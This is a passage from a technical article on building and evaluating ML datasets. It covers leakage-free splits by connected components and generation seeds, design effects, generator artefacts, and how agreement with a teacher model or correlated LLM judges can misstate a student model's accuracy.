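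The method also handles rows that involve two documents, where a single document identifier is not enough. In *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026), a study of plagiarism detection, each row pairs a suspicious file with a possible source, and the same file can occur in several rows. The study treated files as nodes and rows as edges, kept each connected component whole, and recorded zero overlap in all 20 splits. Ignoring such links can cause a large overlap. In *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026), where an edge joins two related pieces of music, splitting the edges at random left 54% of the test nodes in the training or validation data as well.

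Adding articles to the corpus can cause a problem that doesn't arise when documents are assigned by a hash of their identifiers. A new article may share text with one component in the training set and another in the held-out set, which merges them into one component that spans both sets. The simplest solution is to leave the new article out of all the sets and keep the old assignment.

Rows in the same component, like rows from the same article, are not independent evidence. On the rebuilt migration split, memory appeared to raise the average score per pair by 0.029, but 88% of that gain came from one target shared by 42 of the 374 test pairs. When Grynets and colleagues averaged within each target first, the gain was 0.005, and its interval included zero.

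### When the components are too large

Every extra kind of edge makes the separation stricter and the components larger. Suppose the team also wants to test on unseen newspapers and joins all articles from the same paper. The newspaper edges alone give two components, {A, E} and {B, C, D}. The painkiller report links the Courier to the Herald, so adding the shared-text edges joins all five articles into one component, which makes a split impossible.

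The same thing happened in the migration data. When Grynets and colleagues grouped by both target and documentation family, 1,754 of the 1,833 pairs (96%) fell into a single component. Grouping by target alone gave 664 components, the largest with 51 pairs. They chose to group by target because the answers had leaked through shared targets. As a result, 88 of the 113 documentation families in the new test set also occur in training, so the score measures performance on new answers on partly familiar topics.

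Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured the effect in six collections of instructions and similar texts, cut into steps or short passages. They joined passages with nearly the same text, then passages from the same document, then applied both rules together. The table gives the share of all passages in the largest component.

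| Collection | Same text | Same document | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| Human Know-How (how-to articles) | 0.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| OpenPI (how-to articles) | 1.9% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| X-WLP (laboratory protocols) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Two of the six collapsed, but Zheng and Xu included MyFixit because they already knew about its collapse, so this doesn't estimate how often collapse happens. The clinical images still fell into thousands of groups when edges linked both similar images and images from the same article, which shows that two kinds of edge can be combined without causing collapse.

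A dataset with one large component can sometimes still be split. MyFixit's large component could go into the training set, with the test set drawn from the other 58% of passages. But those passages lack the stock phrases that link repair guides, so they may not be typical. In Doc2Dial, the same approach would leave only about 380 of 31,602 passages for the test set.

Another option is to cut the large component into smaller ones. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* takes this approach but warns that the cuts can separate related pieces of music, which brings back some leakage.

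*Refnd*, a software package, adds a step to deal with that leakage. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, designed it for biochemical data, where molecules belong to families but often have no family label. The package infers the edges from a distance f between samples, joining two whenever

f(xᵢ, xⱼ) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the user sets. Comparing every pair would take time proportional to n² for n samples, so it uses an approximate search that takes about n log n. If the components are small enough, it assigns them whole. If one is too large, it can divide the component into *communities*, which are clusters with many edges inside and few between them, and assign those. It then deletes every training sample that has an edge to a test sample.

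With both kinds of edge, the team's five articles form one component. If the team put D in the held-out set, this last step would delete B and C, because they come from the same newspaper as D. A and E would remain for training. A was connected to D only through B, so deleting B separates them. The method therefore makes a split possible by discarding some data. Bai and colleagues also leave the test set unchanged and delete related files from training. In a collection of piano performances, their detector kept about 99% of the material that was safe to use.

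Lavertu and colleagues tested the package on predicting how well each of 11,059 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, stops bacteria from growing. They joined peptides that were at least 50% identical. The correlation between predicted and measured potency fell from 0.664 with a random split to 0.505 with Refnd's split for a small neural network, and from 0.599 to 0.516 for a linear model. The training sets were the same size, so the deleted data did not cause these drops. The network's lead over the linear model disappeared, so that lead had probably come from recognising families of similar peptides. Lavertu and colleagues argue that the lower scores are more realistic, but they did not check them against peptides from outside the dataset.

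### Should natural repetition stay in the test?

Some of the overlap between training and test data will also occur when people use the student. A company that receives the same order form every week wants to know how well a classifier handles that form, and the buyers in Gupta's purchase data reorder the same goods. Removing all repetition would make the test harder than the work the student will do. Bai and colleagues similarly accept that training and test sets can intentionally share works if the aim is to evaluate new performances of known pieces.

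The argument works for forms and repeat orders but is much weaker for second scans, since few users will ask a classifier to label a page already in its training set. It also assumes that the overlap in the test set resembles the overlap in use. In RVL-CDIP, the 35% overlap reflects how someone sampled old tobacco files, and an office with different paperwork could see far more or far less repetition.

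Lavertu and colleagues suggest that developers collect a sample of the data the model will receive in use and measure how far each item is from its nearest neighbour in the training set. Developers then set τ so that the distances between test and training items follow a similar pattern. This leaves a realistic amount of similarity in the test, but it requires a sample of real inputs, which a new project may not have.

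Reporting separate scores for familiar and new material, as Gupta did, does not require such a sample. For RVL-CDIP, the score on familiar pages, those with a duplicate, can be calculated from the published averages. The word-frequency classifier scored 88.9% overall and 84.7% on the 65% of pages without a duplicate, so it must have scored about 96.6% on the rest. The same calculation gives LayoutLMv3 about 98.1% on pages with a duplicate, compared with 93.0% on pages without one. LayoutLMv3 therefore leads by about 1.5 points on familiar pages and about 8 points on new ones.

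A user can then weight the two scores to match their own mix of pages. The word-frequency classifier would get about 93% of an office's pages right if 70% of them resembled training pages, and about 86% if only 10% did, provided the pages were otherwise like those in RVL-CDIP. Splitting the score also takes little extra work, since it can be done with the saved outputs of a finished run, as Grynets and colleagues did.

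The unfamiliar part of a leaky test set is a poor substitute for a grouped split, though, because items without relatives may be unusual in other ways, like the one-off purchases in Gupta's data. In one random split of the peptides, the linear model's correlation was 0.448 on the 231 test peptides that were at most 50% identical to anything in training, versus an average of 0.516 on Refnd's test sets. The team could avoid the problem by reserving two test sets from the start. One would contain whole components and be used for the score on new material. The other would contain a single article from each of several large components, with the rest of each component left in training.

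## What changes when the text is generated too?

When people write the articles, each document identifier roughly corresponds to a separate piece of writing, but this may not hold for generated text. Suppose the team writes 1,000 short briefs, such as "a local news item about a flu clinic, with advice on doses", and asks a model for twenty passages from each. Each of the 20,000 passages can have its own identifier, so a split on identifiers will show no overlap. But if the team holds out a fifth of the passages at random, nearly every brief will have passages on both sides of the split, just as nearly every article did under a row split.

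A *seed* is the phrase, brief or source text from which a generator produces many rows. (It is unrelated to the random seed that controls a shuffle.) Passages from one seed share a subject and the label the developers asked for, and often the same facts, so the seed has to be the split unit.

### Keeping each seed on one side

The pilot for *SHELF* had this structure. SHELF is a benchmark that tests how well software sorts library material, and language models wrote all of its documents. Its developer, Michael Bommarito, starts each of the newer documents from a brief that fixes the subject, genre, topics, audience, register, region and length. In the pilot, eight models each wrote a document from each of 600 briefs. Splitting by document divided 598 of those briefs between splits. By the same arithmetic as for sibling passages, a random 60/20/20 split would leave only about ten briefs whole.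 Bommarito stores a hash of the brief with each document, and grouping by that hash left no brief divided.

The grouping covers only part of the released corpus. Of SHELF's 62,899 documents, 42,532 date from before Bommarito stored the briefs, so they can't be grouped by brief and keep their original document-level split. The main results use the whole corpus, so for two thirds of the documents, versions of the same brief may be on different sides of the split.

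A simple template can cause the same problem. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) set out to build a classifier that reads a patient's complaint in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and rates it critical, urgent or routine. A program made each row by adding an opening, a time of onset, some context and a closing line to a symptom phrase. For the first corpus, it turned 184 phrases into a million rows in four languages.

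One of the two splits of this corpus held out whole "families" of rows, but the same phrase could occur in more than one family. All 114,321 evaluation rows used a phrase that was also in the training set, and the phrase determined the label. The only two overlap counts that anyone looked at, for shared families and for evaluation rows repeated word for word in the training set, were both zero. The software had recorded the phrase overlap in the manifest from the beginning, but nobody read that field.

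For a second corpus, Bayizere kept two phrases together if one contained the other. This missed a common case, in which a complaint had one phrase for a patient ("I have a fever and a rash") and another for a relative speaking about the patient. The verb forms differ, and the stored phrases usually begin differently. For fever with a rash, the two phrases share only 40% of their words, below the project's 85% threshold for near-duplicates. Of 61 complaints with both phrases, 60 had them in separate groups, though Bayizere marks this count as not reproducible. The solution was to group phrases using the authoring records, which list the phrases written for each complaint.

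Someone who receives such a corpus as a plain list of rows can't recover those groups by comparing strings, so developers should store the seed with each row when they generate it.

Seeds can also duplicate one another. For English, French and Swahili, Bayizere's project used a list of 2,400 cues, each describing a complaint to put into words, but 100 were repeats. A repeated cue led to the same sentence about 96% of the time. Seeds with the same content should count as one, and developers can group them with the connected-components method.

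A generated text can also have several parents. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) used six open models to write training texts for classifiers that sort assistive-technology patents into 64 categories, such as cochlear implants. Each prompt contained three real patents as examples. The smallest setting had only 165 real training patents and more than 20,000 generated texts per model, so each patent appeared in hundreds of prompts. Joining every text to its examples would probably put everything in one connected component.

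Splitting the real documents before generating any text avoids this problem. Yousefiramandi and Cooney fixed a test set of 2,051 real patents and used generated text only for training. The examples in the prompts must also come from the training split, or pieces of test patents will end up in the training data.

### How many independent tests are there?

Splitting by seed keeps the two sides apart, but the rows on each side are still related to each other. Survey statisticians measure the cost with the *design effect*. Suppose the n rows in the held-out set come from seeds with m rows each. Let ρ, the *intra-cluster correlation*, measure how much more alike the results are for two rows from the same seed than for rows from different seeds. Then

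design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, rows from the same seed are no more alike than any others, so each row counts as a separate observation. If ρ is 1, the student gets all the rows from a seed right or all of them wrong, so each seed counts as one observation.

In Bayizere's second corpus, the set used for reporting has 17,942 rows from nine sentences, or about 1,994 rows per sentence. The last column below gives the standard error for a student with 90% accuracy.

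| ρ | Effective sample size | Standard error at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,942 | 0.2 points |
| 0.01 | about 860 | 1.0 points |
| 0.1 | about 90 | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | about 18 | 7.1 points |
| 1 | 9 | 10.0 points |

Bayizere did not estimate ρ or apply a design effect, so we don't know which line of the table applies. ρ could plausibly be high, because the rows generated from each sentence repeat it with different text around it and have the same label. Even a correlation of 0.01 would make 95% of the rows redundant.

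More rows per sentence would barely help, because as m grows, the effective size approaches but never exceeds the number of seeds divided by ρ. At ρ = 0.5, doubling the rows per sentence would add less than a hundredth of a row to the effective size.

The formula assumes that every seed has the same number of rows, and uneven seeds reduce the effective size further. By Bayizere's count, one of the nine sentences supplies half of the rows. The effective size is then at most about 3.6 for ρ = 1 and about 7 for ρ = 0.5. That count must be slightly off, since it exceeds the number of rows with any single label by 13, but the groups are certainly uneven. Scores for single classes depend on even fewer sentences. Four sentences are critical, four are urgent and one is routine, so misreading one critical sentence lowers *recall*, the share of critical rows that the student finds, by about 25 points.

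Bayizere's software doesn't need ρ because it resamples. It draws sentences at random with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times to measure how much the score varies. It reports no score when there are too few sentences, such as nine. It requires 710 distinct sentences to confirm that accuracy is above 82% when the true figure is 86%.

The same formula gives a smaller reduction for the team's original data. At ρ = 0.1, the 8,000 held-out passages are worth about 2,760 independent ones, and at ρ = 0.5 about 760. In the worst case, they are worth only 400, the number of articles. SHELF's pilot has eight versions of each brief, so its design effect can't exceed 8.

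How high ρ is depends on the generator and the task. Bayizere says counting seeds is too pessimistic when the generator, as language models often do, changes the syntax or content of each text instead of just its wrapping, or when the wording is part of what the student must recognise, as in identifying an author. The practical course is to save the result for every row and see whether the errors cluster in a few seeds.

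Extra rows can also add less to training than their number suggests. Yousefiramandi and Cooney measured *micro F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when categories are missed or wrongly assigned. BERT-for-Patents, a language model specialised in patents, scored 0.120 when they trained it on the 165 real patents and 0.702 when they added the best set of generated texts. But repeating the 165 patents until the training set was about as large gave 0.678, so most of the rise came from the amount of training rather than new content. The generated texts helped another model, ModernBERT, more. It scored 0.622 with them and 0.354 with repetition.

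### When origin gives away the label

A seed split has no effect on patterns that run through all of a generator's texts. A *generator artefact* is a pattern that comes from the model or prompt that wrote the data rather than from the task, such as a recurring phrase, a typical length or a way of using punctuation. An artefact that is equally common in every class does not help predict the label. Artefacts become a problem when the classes, or the two sides of a comparison, come from different sources.

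Suppose half of the team's passages contain medical advice and half don't. Model A writes 90% of those with advice and 10% of those without, and model B writes the rest. A student that has learned only to recognise model A's style will score 90% on a held-out set with the same mix. It will score 50% on new passages that all come from model A, half of them with advice. Splitting by brief would not expose this, because the held-out briefs went to the same two models in the same proportions.

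Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, found an extreme case that involved no language model. They wanted to predict which entries the *New Yorker*'s editors would pick as finalists in its cartoon caption contest. The finalists came from the magazine's own data service, and the other entries came from a research platform. Although they kept all captions from one contest on the same side of the split, a probe still separated finalists from other entries with an AUC of 99.6%.

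The probe relied mostly on typography. The magazine's captions had curly quotation marks, while the others had straight ones or none. After Spangher and colleagues standardised quotation marks and dashes, the probe's AUC fell to 73.0%.

The cleaning was still incomplete. Twenty-four kinds of punctuation and symbols, such as line breaks and emoji, occurred in the other entries but never in a finalist. Because the editors had tidied the finalists' captions, closing full stops were also more common among them (85% against 69%) and exclamation marks were rarer (1.6% against 12%). A stricter clean-up put both groups in lower case and removed the closing punctuation and most symbols. Simple classifiers then scored between 54% and 58%, a little better than guessing, so nearly all of the apparent skill at predicting the editors' taste had come from formatting.

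They found similar faults in two other collections:

- *Short fiction.* They had downloaded the stories in a magazine's annual top 50 mostly from live websites, and the rest of its longlist from a web archive. A word-based classifier told the two groups apart with an AUC of 79.9%. When both groups came from the archive, it fell to 54.1%.
- *Television comedy.* Fans had transcribed the sketches that aired on *Saturday Night Live*, while software had transcribed the ones cut before broadcast. The probe scored 73%, or 55% when the same software transcribed both.

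In both cases, the fix was to put the two classes through the same pipeline. This can reduce the amount of available data. For example, using only archived copies lowered the share of recoverable top-50 stories from about 66% to about 45%.

People wrote all of these texts, so the cases show what a difference in handling can do. A language model brings habits of its own, and students pick them up. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, tested whether an outsider could tell that a classifier's training data included generated text. Their tasks were judging film reviews, sorting news by topic and detecting spam, with generated text from four language models. They expected a classifier trained on generated text to be more confident on other generated text, so they measured

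average confidence = (1/n) Σ C(xᵢ)_yᵢ

where C(xᵢ)_yᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label yᵢ of text xᵢ. To set a cut-off, they trained reference classifiers with and without generated text. With 200 queries and no access to the classifier's internals, the method was right 86.8% of the time on average.

This is good evidence that traces of the generator survive in the student. Wu and colleagues tested whether they could detect the traces, not how much the traces raise a test score. But a held-out set from the same generator would contain the same traces, so a student that relies on them would look best on that set.

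Prompts also leave traces in the generated text. Yousefiramandi and Cooney named the wanted categories in their prompts, and the models tended to repeat the names. At least one category name appears in half of the real training patents and in 79 to 91% of the generated texts, depending on the model. A classifier tested on such texts could often have found the answer by looking for the name.

Generated data can also be too clean. Bayizere's rows had no capitalised versions, stray spaces or typing errors. When Bayizere put 200 inputs in capitals, the trained classifier changed its answer on 31.5% of them, and a single typing error changed 21.0% of answers. An ordinary held-out set could not have revealed this, since its rows were just as uniform. Bayizere also attributes the changes to the model's text encoding, which treats capitals as different input, and to its low confidence, which means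 that small changes to the input can change its answer.

### Testing for generator artefacts

An artefact can give a model a shortcut to the label through the generator's identity only if the text reveals which generator produced it and that generator is associated with the label. Developers can test these two conditions separately.

One check is to train a classifier to predict which model generated a text, then test it on texts written from new briefs. With eight equally common models, guessing is right 12.5% of the time. A much higher score means that the texts carry recognisable signatures of their generators. These signatures alone do no harm if every generator has the same mix of labels.

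A standard measure for the second condition is *Cramér's V*:

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here n is the number of texts, and k is the number of generators or the number of labels, whichever is smaller. The quantity χ² measures how far the counts for each pair of generator and label are from those expected if the two were unrelated. V ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. V is 0.8 in the example with models A and B.

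In the balanced part of SHELF, which has 18,345 documents by 15 models, V is 0.016 for subject and 0.027 for genre. Assigning subjects to documents at random would give about 0.03 for subject on average, so 0.016 is effectively zero. This part is balanced by design, because every model works from the same briefs. Bommarito limits the claim to this part of the corpus. In the full corpus, one model wrote 47.7% of the documents.

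A balanced plan can become unbalanced during generation. One of the models that Bommarito used returned no document for 14.6% of requests, mostly requests for short texts. If short texts belong mainly to certain genres, that model will be under-represented in those genres. Filters that reject more texts from one class than another also unbalance the data. Developers should therefore calculate V on the texts that remain after generation and filtering.

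A low V does not rule out a pattern shared by all the generators, such as naming the label in the text. For SHELF, Bommarito checked whether documents had their own catalogue labels written in the text. The first check flagged 15 to 20% of documents, mostly by mistake, because a label can also be an ordinary phrase. A narrower check, limited to labels presented as labels, for example in a heading, flagged 2.48% of the older documents and under 0.5% of the newer ones.

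Another way to find shared habits is to predict the label from features that should be irrelevant. Spangher and colleagues compared a classifier that used short sequences of characters with one that used whole words. If the character version does clearly better, it is probably using punctuation or formatting to predict the label. On the captions, the gap was 4.6 points before the stricter clean-up and 1.1 points after it. To check that their methods could find a known artefact, they also added a footnote mark to 55% of the jokes in one class and 15% in the other.

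These probes detect only what they can represent, and a model's output can carry signals that no reader would notice. A more direct test is to hold out a whole generator. Take a collection shaped like SHELF's pilot, with 600 briefs and eight models, and hold out a fifth of the briefs and one model:

| | 480 training briefs | 120 held-out briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Seven training models | 3,360 texts for training | 840 texts for the first test |
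| Held-out model | 480 texts, unused | 120 texts for the second test |

Both tests use the same unseen briefs, so the difference between their scores reflects which models wrote the texts. If the student does much worse on the second test, it has probably relied on patterns in the writing of the seven training models. A test of 120 texts is small, so developers should repeat it with each model held out in turn. They should also hold out models from the same company together, since those may write in similar ways. The balanced part of SHELF includes models from 11 laboratories, which is enough variety for this.

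Even this test misses whatever all the models have in common, so developers also need text that people wrote. Bommarito compared results on SHELF's subject tasks with results on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and on real catalogue records. Methods that did better on SHELF generally did better on the human material too, but the scores themselves did not carry over. A library can therefore use SHELF to help choose between methods, but not to estimate how often the chosen method will be right.

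Bommarito also cites an experiment by Gill and colleagues, who had models write new versions of two reading tests. The new versions met the guidelines for the original tests but were easier for models to answer. Generated test sets may therefore overstate a student model's performance even when a text's origin doesn't reveal its class. The labels may also be wrong, because a model asked for a passage without medical advice can include some anyway.

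### Generated training texts and real test texts

When the test texts are human-written, a pattern in the generated training texts helps the student only if human writing shares it. A student trained on generated texts can score far below one trained on real texts. In one comparison with a fixed number of training examples, Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained BERT-for-Patents on generated texts alone, and it scored 0.290 on the real test patents. Training on the 165 real patents, repeated to reach the same number of examples, gave 0.678, and the best mixture of real and generated texts gave 0.704. Some of the gap comes from the kind of text they requested, since three of their four prompt types asked for something other than a patent, such as a list of questions and answers.

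Real test texts still need checking against the generated training texts, because a generator can produce a near-copy of a test document that was never in its prompt. Public documents such as patents may have been in the generator's own training data, and formulaic writing can lead to near-matches by chance.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney first made sure that no real training patent came from the same patent family, meaning the same underlying invention, as a validation or test patent. They then compared the generated texts with the real validation and test patents in two ways:

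| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Shared words, with rare words counting more (1 means the same words in the same proportions) | They removed 0.3 to 0.8% of each model's texts for scoring above 0.95. The highest remaining score against a test patent was 0.91, and the average was 0.27. |
| Meaning, as measured by PatentSBERTa, a language model trained on patents | After the removal, no text scored above 0.88 against a test patent, and 99% scored below about 0.71. |

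Close copies are therefore too rare to explain much of the classifier's score. But the word threshold is lenient. A text with a similarity score of 0.91 may share most of its wording with a test patent, and it stayed in the training set. A stricter audit would lower the threshold, retrain the classifier, and check whether its score changes. It would also compare the real training patents with the test patents, to show how similar patents on the same subject normally are.

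Yousefiramandi and Cooney also audited the category names by replacing them with a neutral marker in both the training and the evaluation texts. The score fell from 0.702 to 0.654, and the score without any generated text fell from 0.120 to 0.109, so the names account for only a small part of the improvement. The categories whose names were most overused in the generated texts were also not the ones that improved most.

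In a separate test, they removed the names from the instructions in the prompts and generated the texts again. The score fell from 0.693 to 0.593, a larger drop than masking had caused. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models had less guidance about what to write. They left the example patents in the prompts unchanged, so a model could still pick up names or other wording tied to a category from those examples.

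## What does a score mean when one model labels both sides?

The team's 94% measures how often the student agrees with the teacher, no matter how cleanly the data was split by article, because the teacher also labelled the held-out passages. The gap between this figure and the student's accuracy depends on how often the teacher is wrong and which passages the student labels differently.

### From agreement to accuracy

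Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 held-out passages yes or no and is right on 900, and the student agrees with the teacher on 950. On the other 50 passages, exactly one of the two models is right, because there are only two possible labels.

| Where the 50 disagreements fall | Teacher's errors corrected | New errors | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on passages the teacher got right | 0 | 50 | 85% |
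| Independently of the teacher's errors | 5 | 45 | 86% |
| Half on the teacher's errors | 25 | 25 | 90% |
| All on the teacher's errors | 50 | 0 | 95% |

All four students have the same 95% score. In general, if a is the teacher's accuracy, d the share of items on which the two disagree, and c the share on which the student corrects the teacher, then

accuracy = a − d + 2c

With more than two labels, a student can disagree with an incorrect teacher label and still be wrong, so the middle rows are slightly lower. The range is still 85% to 95%.

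Another way to write the relationship holds for any number of labels:

agreement − accuracy = (share of items with the same wrong label) − (share of items the student corrects)

In the independent case, the student repeats 95 of the teacher's errors and corrects 5, so agreement is 9 points above accuracy.

A student model's agreement score falls when it corrects the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 passages with 90% accuracy. A student that copies every label has 100% agreement and 90% accuracy. A student that departs from the teacher on 50 passages, and is right each time, has 95% agreement and 95% accuracy, so a team that chose by agreement would choose the less accurate student.

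In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. They used one accurate model's answers as the key and scored the others against it. Models less accurate than the one supplying the key scored too high, because they shared some of its errors. More accurate models scored too low, because they got no credit for answering correctly where the key was wrong.

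Students sometimes outperform their teachers, as in the media-bias project. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026), a student scored 0.771 and its teacher 0.577 on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. The paper's explanation is that the smaller student could not reproduce the teacher's quirks and kept mainly the useful signal. The gain was visible only because the evaluation was independent of the teacher.

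### Which errors does a student copy?

A student model can learn any error that follows a pattern, such as flagging every sentence that mentions a dose. Random errors are harder to learn because nothing in the text predicts them.

Badanin (2026) measured the copying in *CHSM8*. CHSM8 is a chess program that plays in a style the user describes in words. Training it required style descriptions for 30 million "game sides" (one player's moves in one game). The teacher, Google's Gemma-4-31B, wrote five descriptions for each of 3 million sides. A much smaller student, Gemma-3-1B, learned from these and described most of the rest.

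Badanin could check some claims against the board without using a model. A text-matching program searched for five kinds of false statement, such as a sacrifice that never happened or an exchange of queens in a game where the queens stayed on.

| Labels used to train the student | Student's labels that contradict the board |
|---|---|
| All of Gemma-4-31B's labels, of which about 4.7% contradict the board | 4.5% |
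| Only Gemma's sets of five with no contradicted description | 0.5% |
| Gemma's labels mixed with those of a second teacher, Apertus-v1.5-70B | 14–19% |

About 16.5% of the labels from Apertus contradicted the board. Apertus's most common error was describing a sacrifice that never happened, which it did in 58 of 76 audited games. Students trained on the mixture also invented sacrifices.

The similar error rates, 4.5% and 4.7%, don't show that the student and the teacher made mistakes on the same games. But the student trained on all of Gemma's labels reproduced the teacher's claims about each game slightly better than a second run of the teacher did. If teacher agreement were the only measure, this student would appear to have nothing left to learn, even though about one in 22 labels contradicted the board.

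The drop to 0.5% is real but overstates the improvement, because Badanin used the same five checks to choose the training labels and to grade the result. Errors that those checks don't cover go undetected in both steps. In a broader check, a third model extracted claims about 12 aspects of style and compared them with the measured features of the game. About 12% of the teacher's checkable claims had no support, and an early version of the student did no better.

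A test set labelled by a model can also fail to show an improvement. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) describes a program trained to find names, addresses and other personal details so that they can be removed from a text. Most of its training labels came from frontier models. Adding human-annotated data to the training set raised the F1 score by ten points on human-labelled tests. It made essentially no difference on model-labelled tests, so a developer who had only those would have concluded that the human data were useless.

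Some of those ten points may reflect different labelling conventions rather than errors, since human annotators and models can differ on what to mark and where a detail begins and ends. The two tests also used different texts. Still, only the human-labelled tests could show that the student's conventions had moved closer to people's.

### Asking a second model

An easy way to check the teacher's labels is to have a model from another developer label the same items. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) describes this check for Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions, such as which of twelve topics a message belongs to. The teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, wrote texts to fit a given answer. In a second call, Qwen was given only the text and chose an answer, and Khan and L discarded every item on which the two answers differed. Google's Gemma-4-31B then labelled the test items without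 access to Qwen's labels.

| Test set | Items | Gemma gave Qwen's label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 106 | 99.1% |
| Mixture of seven categories | 224 | 97.3% |
| Tickets in JSON format | 58 | 96.6% |
| Hardware failures | 82 | 95.1% |
| Twelve topics | 195 | 94.4% |

These figures are good evidence that Qwen did not label by a rule of its own. If it had used one like the rule about doses, Gemma's labels would probably have departed from it more often.

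The agreement figures are weaker evidence that the labels are right. The filter had already removed many difficult items, making high agreement easier to reach. On questions about urgency, Qwen's two calls agreed only 48% of the time, and the comparison with Gemma has no separate figure for that category. The filter also can't remove errors that Qwen makes both times. Khan and L accept that their test sets measure agreement with Qwen, not human ground truth, and call a human-labelled replication the most important follow-up.

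A second model's agreement with the labeler also helps interpret the student's score. On hardware failures, the fine-tuned student matched Qwen's label 96.3% of the time, about as often as Gemma did. A score above that level may only mean that the student has learned more of Qwen's labeling habits.

When each item has one right answer, a disagreement means at least one model is wrong. The two models disagreed on 5.6% of items across the twelve topics, so their error rates must add up to at least 5.6%. Agreement doesn't limit how high those rates could be, because both models can give the same wrong answer.

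### How often do different models make the same mistake?

If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong on an item is

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated, and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for "false agreement", where two models accept the same false claim. For two labellers that are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, it gives:

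| ρ | Both wrong | First labeller's errors exposed by the second | Errors among the labels they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% | 3.9% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

The two middle values are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured across five datasets and 15 open models from five families. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At these correlations, a second labeller is useful, but much less so than an independent one.

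Choosing a second model from a different family barely reduced shared errors. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one kind of probe, and 8.4% and 8.9% with another. One reason is that the first term of the formula depends only on the models' accuracy. Lower correlation reduced false agreement by about one percentage point, while rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The second model's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as whether it comes from another company. The family comparison used probes on the models' internal states, but errors in the models' direct answers were similarly correlated overall (0.25, against 0.28 for the probes).

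Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the written answers of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference for each of 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of rows from one seed also works for votes:

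effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine models were therefore equivalent to about two independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Errors were almost as correlated across families (0.389) as within them (about 0.44), and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.603. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

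People also disagree about many of these items, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. But the nine models still counted as only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. On RewardBench, a test with fixed reference answers, the correlation was 0.44. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation on the original task from 0.391 to 0.456.

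Newer and better models may not solve the problem. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when different companies built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

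Some shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found one for which the key was B but every model answered D. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, and its excess of shared wrong answers was not statistically significant. Faulty keys can't explain the whole pattern, though, because Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between models' answers on a curated set of simple statements, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", where the key has almost no errors.

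They also describe a way to find some shared errors without human labels. Developers ask both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. For example, the team could ask whether a passage contains medical advice and then whether it contains none. The method finds only contradictions, so it would miss a report of forty tablets that both models consistently labeled as advice. With the models' general tendency to answer "yes" removed, the method exposed 30% to 78% of the false agreements, depending on the dataset.

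### Preference leakage

A student's labels can be checked against a reference, but when a student writes whole answers, developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. It defines preference leakage as the extra credit such a judge gives the student, beyond what an equally capable but unrelated judge would give.

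They distinguish three relationships between generator and judge:

- *Same model.* One model writes the training data and judges the student.
- *Inheritance.* Developers built one of the two by training further on the other, or by training on its output.
- *Same family.* The two are versions or sizes of one line of models, such as GPT, with similar designs and overlapping training data.

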